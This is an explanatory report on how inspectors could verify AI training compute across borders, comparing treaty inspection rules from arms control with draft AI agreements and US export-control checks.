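# Cross-border inspection and audit of AI training compute

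## What would be inspected, and whose permission is needed

In a cross-border inspection of AI training compute, inspectors working for one state or an international body check the computing power ("compute") that a developer uses to build an AI model in another state. Governments have inspected nuclear material, chemical plants and missiles this way for decades. For AI they have mostly draft international proposals, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) described as still conceptual or in early negotiation.

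Inspectors would check training runs, the computations that produce or substantially change a model. A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, chips repeatedly pass text, images or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, so a run's size can be measured by its total FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and chip speed is measured in FLOP per second.

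People confuse computing speed, measured in operations per second, with the total number of operations used to train a model. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) gives the European Union's legal threshold as 10²⁵ operations per second, but the EU's AI Act counts total operations. An inspector can work out a site's speed from a list of its chips, but to work out the total they also need to know how long the chips ran and what they were running. Above a total of 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and puts extra duties on its developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that the largest known training run, which produced Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the threshold.

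Runs of this size need tens of thousands of specialised chips, wired together to work as one machine, in a data centre with heavy power and cooling. That is the main reason governments look at hardware first. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates compute, data, algorithms and finished models on how easily an outsider can detect them, keep people from using them and measure them, and on how few suppliers make them. Compute scored high on all four. Algorithms scored low on detection and exclusion, and data and finished models were also hard to detect. Everything except hardware is hard to control because anyone can easily copy a file, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict an encryption algorithm, RSA, and failed. A chip that is busy with one user's work, however,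 is unavailable to everybody else. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, relies on the same argument and adds that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

The claim that compute is easy to verify holds better for chips than for training runs. Sastry's group notes that there is still no full standard for measuring a run's compute. That measurement is also only a proxy for what a model can do. Ansari lists ways to stay under a compute threshold: training a model on a stronger model's outputs, adapting an existing model, or splitting a run across sites that report separately. An inspector with a perfect count of operations could still miss a dangerous model that someone built with little compute.

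### How long inspectors have

Data centres use different chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI defines one H100-equivalent as the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Training never reaches this peak because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. A reasonable estimate is 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per H100. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), an announcement of new models, reports 3.9×10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip for a run on 32,000 chips, but does not name the type of chip.

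Ten thousand H100s at that rate perform 4×10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Dividing 10²⁵ by 4×10¹⁸ gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Ten thousand chips is no longer many. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its figure for Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July 2026. The same division for larger sites and larger runs gives:

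| H100-equivalents at work | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5×10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 145 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 2 weeks |

These times are optimistic because they assume that the developer uses the whole site for one run and that a million chips run as efficiently together as ten thousand, which they probably don't. But smaller sites can also be fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is about 80,000 H100-equivalents, enough to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days.

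Suppose an informant reports a forbidden run on day 10 of its 29 days. Inspectors who get in within the next 19 days can observe the rest of it. If they arrive on day 40, the chips will be doing something else and the finished weights may already be in another country, so the inspectors will have to depend on logs and records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names doctored logs as an obvious way to defeat a data centre inspection. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes three days, less time than two foreign ministries usually need to exchange letters. A check on a run of this size therefore has to start before the run does, under permission that already exists, or use evidence that outlasts the run. Case-by-case permission is better suited to counting the chips in a building, because moving 100,000 installed chips takes longer than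 copying a file.

Inspectors have the least time when the compute threshold is low and the site is large, because the site can reach the threshold quickly. They have more time with frontier training runs. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and estimates that runs longer than roughly nine months don't make economic sense. A little over 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in nine months, so that is roughly the smallest cluster that would be practical for a run of that size. Inspectors would have most of a year to respond to such a cluster, though it might go unnoticed.

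### Who holds a key to the door

Several parties could have a say in an inspection of the Start Campus site at Sines, Portugal. Epoch AI lists Nscale as the site's owner and Microsoft as its user. It puts the site's capacity at 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, which is enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine days.

Portugal is the host state. Its police can force entry, and Portuguese and EU law determine what a company there must show officials. Nscale, a British company, operates the computing. An operator can admit people to the halls and ordinarily keeps records of chip-hours, network traffic and power draw for billing. Microsoft is the tenant. It knows what the chips were computing and has the code, data and training logs. The United States is the supplier state, which controls the export of advanced AI chips and can attach conditions to a sale. It can also give Microsoft orders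 because the company has its headquarters there, and Britain can do the same with Nscale.

No one in this list can grant access to everything. An operator can prove that 30,000 chips ran at full capacity for nine days but may not know what they produced. A tenant can provide training logs but cannot authorise a foreign official to enter a building in Portugal. Ownership is also a poor guide to use. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic, a competing developer, as its user. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of who uses AI chips, as distinct from who owns them.

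Sites like Sines are in the minority. Of the 96 large AI data centres that Epoch AI covers, more are in the United States than in any other country, though some are elsewhere, including two in the Malaysian state of Johor. For a typical American site, the United States is the host state, the supplier state and the home state of both companies. A foreign government that wants to inspect the site can ask only the US government, and has no leverage if it refuses unless a treaty provides some.

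### Why a foreign official needs consent

On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* collided on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. The court ruled in favour of Turkey in 1927.

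Two rules in the *Lotus* judgment are directly relevant to data centres. A state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. Within its own territory, a state has wide discretion to apply its laws to people, property and acts abroad. Later treaties reversed the outcome for collisions at sea, but the territorial rule stands, and lawyers still cite the case for it.

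American inspectors cannot enter the halls at Sines on the authority of American law alone, however good their evidence. The US government can order Microsoft, in the United States, to hand over the records it controls, and punish the company there if it refuses. Such an order may produce training logs, but it does not give inspectors access to the building to count chips.

Foreign officials who inspect a data centre under their own government's authority need the host government's consent, even if the operator has invited them. A company can hire a private auditor without that consent, because the auditor exercises no state power. The host government can consent to a single visit, or in advance through a treaty. Some states have gone further and agreed to "data embassies", where another state's law governs part of a data centre.

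The legal basis for an inspection therefore depends on who sends the inspectors. A host state that audits a data centre on its own soil needs no other government's agreement. Host states have the clearest right to inspect, but so far they have made little use of it. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none of them has an independent technical means to check them. The American reporting duty lapsed when President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, and the British government tests models only by agreement with their developers. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, and Wasil and colleagues judge that the expertise exists but that governments have yet to settle what standard a data centre should meet.

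When a foreign state does the auditing, the *Lotus* rule applies in full. States do inspect sites abroad where the host has agreed. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks the buyers and users of exported defence goods, sometimes after delivery. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, in which each side's inspectors counted the other's weapons.

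An international body also works by consent, which states give when they join, and its inspectors serve the organisation instead of a rival government. The usual models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. How far a member can still refuse inspection depends on the treaty's terms and voting rules. Bernabei and colleagues discuss an "IAEA for AI" that would compare what developers say they are training with what their chips are doing, but they doubt that states such as China, France or the Emirates would join readily. By their account, seven years passed between the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and the speech by President Eisenhower that started serious talks. The IAEA's statute then took three years to negotiate and another to enter into force. A similar eleven-year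 process would be slow for AI, where the largest site doubles every seven months.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a lighter approach. A developer would notify its host government or an international body before a large run, and the company renting out the computing power would verify the notice before providing any. Because the check comes before the run, it avoids time pressure. But the approach works only where the rental companies take part, and the Board warns that developers can rent capacity in other jurisdictions to escape checks based on the location of chips.

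### Which checks depend on consent

Wasil and colleagues sort ten ways of verifying an AI agreement by whose cooperation each one needs. The violations they consider are data centres and training runs that break the agreed limits.

| Group | Methods | Whose agreement it needs | Ways to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | None from the suspected state | Underground sites, disguised power use, shell companies, older or home-made chips |
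| Access-dependent | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | The inspected state | Hidden hardware, doctored logs, work moved to an unregistered organisation |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking, automatic reports from chips | States and companies that make the chips | Altered chips or firmware, faked locations |

The grouping is based on what a state can do alone, which is not quite the same as what it may lawfully do. Wasil and colleagues count aerial observation as a national technical means, but an aircraft, unlike a satellite, needs permission to fly over another state. For energy monitoring, they mention both grid data that a government obtains by espionage, which needs nobody's consent but breaks the host's law, and devices that measure the grid directly, which require permission to install.

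With those corrections, the division separates the question of whether a large data centre exists from the question of what ran inside it. A government can often answer the first without asking anyone. The second is harder, and according to Wasil and colleagues, even inspectors on site will probably be unable to detect a forbidden run unless the chips keep activity logs. Such logs have to be built into the hardware, and chips already in use don't have them. Checking a run may therefore take two separate consents, first from the chip-making states and firms to build in the logs, and later from the host state to let inspectors enter.

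Hardware-dependent methods may still require the host state's permission for on-site inspections. The methods are agreed on at the design stage, and the chip then reports automatically, but Wasil and colleagues expect automatic alarms to trigger on-site inspections, which the host must allow.

Most proposed AI agreements rely on inspectors being allowed on site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals, including one by Wasil and colleagues. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice on another's territory. The paper assesses only whether the measures are technically feasible and leaves aside questions of law and sovereignty.

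## Treaty inspections: who may ask, who decides and what refusal means

A state that joins an arms-control treaty can agree in advance to admit inspectors even when it may badly want to keep them out. Drafters of AI treaties borrow mainly from four inspection arrangements. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for challenge inspections. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 provides for on-site inspections after a suspected explosion. The IAEA can demand a special inspection when it finds discrepancies in a state's account of its nuclear material. The United States and Russia gave each other a fixed number of inspection visits a year under several treaties.

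Inspections follow roughly the same steps under each treaty. Someone suspects a violation and asks for an inspection, a council or an agency decides, the inspected state gets notice, a team goes in, and a report follows. The treaties differ mostly in who can stop the process and how late they can do so.

### Who may ask, and on what evidence

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, any member can request an inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. Members should first try to clear up doubts by asking, and the state asked has ten days to answer, but a member can request an inspection without waiting for the answer. The request must set out the information behind the suspicion. The article puts no limit on where that information comes from, so an informant's account could be enough.

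The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty is stricter. A request must rest on readings from the treaty's own sensor network, on information from a state's national technical means, or on both. The state must also have gathered its information in line with international law, including respect for sovereignty. An informant's report alone is not enough. This restriction matters little when the suspected violation is a nuclear explosion, because seismic stations can detect one from far away. But a satellite can show only that a data centre is large and hot, and the best evidence of a forbidden training run may well come from a person who works there. An AI treaty that copied the test ban's rule on evidence would not allow a request based on that person's report alone.

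The IAEA initiates special inspections itself. Its inspectors compare a state's declarations with their own measurements, and the Director General demands the inspection, so no government has to accuse another in public.

Under a bilateral quota, a state can inspect without suspecting a violation. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an Uppsala University study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, describes even closer monitoring under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty also gave each side 20 short-notice visits a year at first, and fewer later. For these visits, and for the 18 a year under New START,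 each side chose which sites to visit from a list the other had declared.

### Who decides

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless the organisation's executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all council members (31 of 41), and the council may stop only a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision, and the council's deliberations may not delay the inspection team. Under some ship-boarding agreements, a flag state's silence similarly counts as consent.

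Under the test ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 council members vote for it within 96 hours of the request. The council would have 51 members, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group. The two states concerned may speak but not vote.

The difference matters a good deal to a suspected state with allies. To stop a chemical weapons inspection, it needs 31 governments to vote against it, on the record, within 12 hours. To stop a test ban inspection, it needs only 22 to abstain or stay away (fewer if the two states concerned hold seats). Many governments that would never publicly defend a violator might abstain to avoid a quarrel.

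The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members and decides most questions by simple majority. Under a bilateral quota, inspections require no vote, and the inspecting side only has to stay within its allotted number.

Governments could also abuse these rights to harass a rival or look at its secrets. If the test ban treaty's council finds a request frivolous, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations, or suspend the accuser's right to make requests or to sit on the council. The chemical weapons council can consider whether an abusive accuser should pay some of the cost, but it has never had occasion to do so.

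### From notice to entry

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X* requires that the inspected state be told of an inspection at least 12 hours before the team lands. The state then has 36 hours from the team's arrival to bring it to the edge of the site. If they disagree about where the edge is, they can negotiate for up to 72 more hours, but the state must still let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival. The team can inspect for up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees. It must send the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning home, and the state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection's end.

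A host could clear out a building in four and a half days, so the drafters added checks at the exits. The host must start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country. Once the inspectors reach the site, they watch the exits themselves and may inspect vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars leaving the site.

These checks suit drums of chemicals but do little at a data centre, because model weights are easy to move. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A network link of 100 gigabits per second could send them abroad in under three minutes.

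A test ban team has to reach the country within six days of the request. The suspected state knows of the accusation for most of that time, because the Director-General must pass the request on within six hours and ask for an explanation, which is due within another 72 hours. The inspection can last 60 days, with a possible extension of 70. The team files a progress report within 25 days of approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to stop it. This slow start and long stay make sense for an underground explosion, which leaves radioactive traces and disturbed rock, but less sense for a training run, which leaves a file and some logs.

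Who the inspectors are depends largely on how many states have joined. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international organisation 47.4% of the time, and bilateral treaties only 4.9%. They take this as strong precedent for an international inspectorate for AI, although slightly more than half the time multilateral treaties have also managed without one. They also point out that a suspect finds it harder to dismiss a neutral team's results as politics. For a challenge inspection, the chemical weapons organisation cannot send nationals of either the accuser or the accused.

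The test ban treaty, which is multilateral, prohibits interference with national technical means in its fourth article. The study is therefore wrong to conclude that such a clause would be new in a multilateral AI treaty. It reports that every such clause in its dataset comes from a bilateral treaty, so the dataset must either omit the test ban treaty's clause or classify it differently.

### How often states have used these rights

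Nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection, as the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms for the period since 1997. Members have instead asked the organisation for ad hoc missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

Syria was the obvious test of challenge inspections. After a chemical attack in Douma on 7 April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed Syrian sites on 14 April. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection and that one of the targets was a questionable choice. The coalition chose missile strikes even though it had identified specific sites, had a week to act and could have used a rule that strongly favoured inspection.

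An unused procedure also becomes harder to carry out. OPCW members are required to make standing arrangements so that an inspection team can travel at once, but in May 2025 many had not done so. Of 193 members, 51 had not named an airport or other point of entry, 107 had given no information about radio frequencies, and 20 had given no useful information about visas. An inspection requested with 12 hours' notice could still fail because the inspectors lacked visas.

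No inspections have taken place under the test ban treaty because it isn't in force. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for it, counts 187 signatures and 178 ratifications. But all 44 states on a special list have to ratify the treaty before it takes effect, and nine haven't, as Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reports. Inspectors can only practise for now, and in its annual report for 2025, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed Namibia as the host of a full field exercise in 2026, the first since 2014.

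Of the short-notice kinds of inspection, bilateral visits have by far the fullest record. American and Russian teams made more than 300 under New START alone. This is probably partly because states inspect each other more readily when nobody has to make an accusation. Each side also had a reason to accept the other's visits, because it wanted to keep its own.

### What happens when a state refuses

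North Korea is the main example. IAEA inspectors found inconsistencies in its first declaration of nuclear material and, by the IAEA's account, asked for more information and for access to two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste. Measurements there could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. According to a United Nations account of the dispute, North Korea refused on the grounds that the buildings were military.

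In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, formally demanded a special inspection, and North Korea rejected that too. The Board endorsed the demand on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), on which its inspection agreement depended. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply, by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

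The formal finding came 35 days after the Board's endorsement, and the resolution came 75 days after it. No inspectors had entered the two buildings by then, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The Board did get one thing right that an AI treaty could copy. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* informed members of both North Korea's non-compliance and the agency's inability to verify that no material had been diverted. The agency didn't have to prove that plutonium was missing, because it was enough that North Korea had kept inspectors from checking. Without such a rule, a state that refuses inspection could fairly point out that nobody has proved anything.

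The other treaties also treat refusal as a violation, and none of them lets inspectors enter by force. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention "shall permit" a challenge inspection. If it doesn't, the inspectors record how much access they got, the council reviews their report, and the full membership can then consider penalties. In 2021, members penalized Syria for other breaches by suspending its rights and privileges, after it had failed to declare its full stockpile and carried out chemical attacks, according to the equipment maker Ouvry.

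Under the test ban treaty, the members could suspend a state's rights, recommend collective measures or take the case to the United Nations. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a binding response. The Council was able to adopt a resolution on North Korea's case because China abstained instead of vetoing it.

When Russia stopped admitting American inspectors under New START in 2022, the United States declared it in breach and later withheld data in return. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in early 2026 without a successor. The only penalty for refusal in a bilateral treaty is that the other side can withhold its own cooperation, which works as long as both sides value what they receive.

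Refusing inspection also helps an AI developer more than it helped North Korea. Plutonium stays radioactive, and a sealed building of nuclear waste still holds evidence years later. If a government refused entry during a 29-day training run and the response took as long as it did in 1993, the run would end before the finding of a breach, and the weights could be gone long before the resolution.

### Two drafts for AI

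The most specific inspection rules for AI so far come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task). An earlier draft treaty, in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), only committed the parties to negotiate about investigations by independent evaluators, and did not specify who could trigger one.

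MIRI's two versions differ on exactly this point. The earlier one accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft's *Article III*, an international agency would have a council of 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Nobody has a veto. The If Anyone Builds It draft's *Article X* has these terms for a challenge inspection:

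- A majority of the council must approve it.
- The host must grant access within 24 hours of the agency's call.
- Both the accuser and the inspected party must approve the inspectors.
- No party has to accept more than 20 a year, unless a majority of the council changes the limit.

The required majority needs clarifying. Article X refers to a majority of the council, which would be eight votes. But Article III lets the council meet with two-thirds of its members present and, for matters of substance, counts only those present and voting. If ten members voted, six votes might be enough. A state that wanted to keep inspectors out would certainly raise this discrepancy.

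Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the full agreement in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Its Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. The agreement keeps the book's 24 hours, jointly approved inspectors and limit of 20, but instead of a majority vote, a challenge inspection now "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council."

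A party that sits on the council can block an inspection of itself. The agreement's articles on the council, inspections and disputes contain no rule that a member must stand aside when its own site is in question. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, also requires the council's unanimous consensus for challenge inspections. China and the United States could each veto a visit to one of their own data centres. Other parties have no veto and could face an inspection whenever those two countries agreed on it.

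Scher and colleagues describe the mechanism as modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft follows the convention on access and notice but reverses two of its rules on how an inspection is approved. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object, and the accused has no say in that decision.

One reason for the change is that the agreement is expected to be viable only if both powers join, and decisions are meant to reflect that. The veto also does less harm than it seems to at declared sites, because inspectors from both countries would have to be physically present and give written approval before any run above 10²² FLOP, and at first they would have continuing access to the monitored chips. The veto does its damage at undeclared sites, where no inspectors are posted and challenge inspections are most needed.

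One simple fix, modeled on the old bilateral treaties, would be to make the limit of 20 inspections a year an entitlement as well as a cap on what the council may approve. Each of the two powers could then make up to 20 visits a year to places it chose, without needing the other's vote. INF and New START worked this way, but only for declared sites. Extending the right to any building in the country would be a much larger concession.

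The November draft sets far harsher consequences for refusal than any treaty in force. The council can demand that a violator give up its AI hardware, and can call for sanctions. As a last resort, a single party with credible evidence may also take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. A state cannot easily escape these consequences by withdrawing, as North Korea tried to do, because it must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

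Most of this doesn't apply to the two council members, though, because the council can't find the United States or China in violation without that country's own vote. If one of them blocked an inspection, the other would be left with its own sanctions and, beyond those, sabotage or an attack on a nuclear-armed state. According to the paper, stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. It still seems a bad design to have so few steps between a vetoed inspection and an air strike, when the inspection was supposed to make the air strike unnecessary.

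### One suspected data centre under six rules

In this version of the earlier example, the forbidden run takes place in an undeclared hall with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The informant, a technician, reports it on day 10 of 29. A foreign government that also has satellite images of the cooling equipment asks for an inspection the same day. The host has joined a treaty with one of the six rules, adapted to AI.

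| Rule | Latest entry | Where it would probably stall |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | About day 16, if the team lands on day 11 | Inside the hall, where the host may cover equipment and log off computers |
| Test ban | In the country by day 16 | At the vote, or earlier if the technician is the only real evidence |
| IAEA special inspection | No fixed day | At the host's refusal; a finding at the pace of 1993 would come around day 45 |
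| Bilateral quota | Never | At the list, because the site isn't on it |
| MIRI, book version | About day 12, after a day's search for consensus | Over the choice of inspectors |
| MIRI, November 2025 | One day after the council agrees | At the vote, if the host is the United States or China |

The chemical weapons rule is the best at getting inspectors to a site while the training run is still going, but it works less well once they arrive, because it was written with chemical plants in mind. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host shroud computers and log them off to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take a sample from a pipe, but at a data centre the computers are what they came to inspect. The host would have to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means, which an AI treaty would need to specify in advance.

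Under MIRI's rules, inspectors could enter the site four days sooner, and in the meantime officials could search people as well as vehicles leaving it. Those searches would catch a drive carried out in a pocket, but not data sent over a network cable. The weak point in the book version is that the host must approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of approved people so that disputes over them happen in advance. But neither version sets a deadline for approval or provides for a host that rejects every candidate.

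Nearly all of this would fail at a larger site. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, the whole run takes three days, so it would have ended a week before day 10. Under the chemical weapons rules, a host that used all its allotted time could keep inspectors out until the run was over, even if the request came in the first hour. Such a site would reach the November draft's lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, so 24-hour access would also come too late.

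### Letting an alarm make the accusation

The chemical weapons rule is as favourable to inspection as a treaty rule is likely to get, yet no state has ever used it. Changing the voting majority won't help if no state is willing to request an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this reluctance to politics, arguing that states avoid requesting formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. They propose a system in which governments would not have to make the accusation. A monitoring network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in cloud computing and any information operators volunteer. An anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection.

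The diagnosis is plausible, but an empty record can't prove it. Governments may also have kept quiet to protect their intelligence sources, or found the ad hoc missions good enough. MIRI's drafts partly adopt the same remedy. The council can take up a case based on its technical staff's analysis, without a request from any state, but it still has to vote. The test ban's negotiators were planning a worldwide sensor network of 337 facilities when they decided against an automatic trigger, so a government has to request an inspection even when the sensors supply the evidence.

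The paper gives no false-alarm rate and leaves the calibration of the alarms for later work. A system that checked every data centre once a day and raised a false alarm once in 1,000 checks would be a good one. A data centre's power use can jump because a new customer has arrived, engineers are testing equipment, or somebody has started a legal training run.

| Data centres watched | False alarms a year | Error rate needed to stay within 20 a year |
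|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 1 in 1,825 |
| 1,000 | 365 | 1 in 18,250 |
| 10,000 | 3,650 | 1 in 182,500 |

The figure of 20 is MIRI's yearly limit for one party. The limit would be reached first in the United States, which has the most large sites. Epoch AI covers roughly a hundred large AI data centres. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, would bring in many more sites, at least until their owners moved the chips into monitored facilities.

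Suppose there is one real violation a year and the system always catches it. With 100 sites, one inspection in 38 would find a violation. With 1,000 sites, one in 366 would. Inspectors and hosts would both soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Worse, a cheat could use up the year's limit of 20 inspections by deliberately setting off alarms at innocent sites in the first months, then start the real run.

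The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the same study, so an AI agency could probably manage a few hundred visits if it could hire the people. By the study's figures, inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 or more for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. But hosts tolerate the IAEA's visits because most of them are routine and carry no accusation. They would be less likely to tolerate a 24-hour ultimatum every day of the year.

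It would be more workable for every alarm to trigger a request for clarification automatically, whichever state it concerned. No government would then need the courage to make the request itself. The test ban treaty already gives a state 48 hours to answer such a request from another state, and a compliant operator could often use its records to explain a jump in power use sooner than that. If these explanations resolved nine alarms in ten, 100 sites would produce about four unnecessary inspections a year and 1,000 sites about 37. Four is well within MIRI's limit, but 37 exceeds it, so monitoring 1,000 sites would require better alarms or a higher limit.

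Even when an inspection is triggered automatically, the state can still turn the inspectors away at the border. If it has a patron that would have deterred other states from accusing it, that patron will also be present when the council discusses how to respond to the refusal.

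## Checks tied to chip exports and to foreign requests

A supplier state can get its inspectors into a foreign data centre without a treaty by making their visits a condition of selling the chips. The buyer agrees before delivery, while it still wants something from that state. If the buyer later breaks the agreement, the state blocks the next shipment, which is a serious threat to a company that has to keep adding newer chips to stay competitive.

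The United States is the most important supplier state because its export rules cover Nvidia's and AMD's chips and many foreign products that depend on American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules.

The buyer's promise doesn't replace the host state's consent, which the *Lotus* rule still requires.

### The Data Center Validated End User programme

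In October 2024 BIS offered foreign data centres a bargain of this kind through its new Data Center Validated End User programme. An approved data centre could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, Federal Register, 2024). The programme was open to data centres wherever the chips needed a licence, except in arms-embargoed countries such as China.

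BIS required applicants to disclose their current and potential customers, their rules on staff access, a description of their network, and an estimate of how much compute each intended use would need. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments would then consider, among other things, whether the applicant agreed to on-site reviews by US government representatives. The reviews were meant to guard against misuse of the computing as well as diversion of the chips.

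The applicant's government also had to approach the Commerce and State departments and give assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. These assurances weren't quite the same as consent to inspections, since a government could have given them in good faith and still refused a visa to an American inspector.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* required every approved data centre to let officials review its records, on site if they asked. It listed wider inspections only as an example of a condition that BIS could write into an approval letter, so Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported only that a data centre "may" have to allow them.

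Twice a year, an approved data centre had to report its stock of chips, when they arrived and who received them, how it was using its compute, and what each customer was doing. These reports were close to a declaration of training runs, but they were slow. The report for January to June was due on 15 July, so if a 29-day run began on 1 January, the report could arrive five and a half months after the run ended.

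The programme no longer exists. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, split the programme into "universal" and "national" versions with different conditions. Four months later, the head of BIS told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that BIS formally removed the data centre authorisation in November 2026. It is unclear whether BIS ever approved any data centre, so the programme is better evidence of what American officials wanted than of what operators and host states would have accepted.

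### Ordinary end-use checks

American officials also make end-use checks, which are older and apply to all kinds of goods. Before a sale, they visit the buyer to see whether it is a real business with a plausible need for the product. After delivery, they may return to see whether the product is where it should be. For AI chips, officials can use these visits to confirm that the company exists and that the shipment reached its building, but they wouldn't normally learn what the chips have been computing.

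The host government can block these visits, and China's has often made them difficult. In April 2004 the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on procedures for the visits, which USINFO (2004), a US government information service, presented as a way to strengthen cooperation. But Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry routinely "constrained" BIS's checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one.

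Half a day might be enough to look at one machine tool, but it is very little time to match the serial numbers of 10,000 chips against a sales record. The host can shorten the time further by choosing when the half-day starts.

BIS cannot punish a foreign ministry for blocking a check, so it punishes the company that the ministry is shielding. In October 2022 it set two deadlines, according to JD Supra. If a check hasn't happened within 60 days of the request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List. If the host government's lack of cooperation still prevents the check 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

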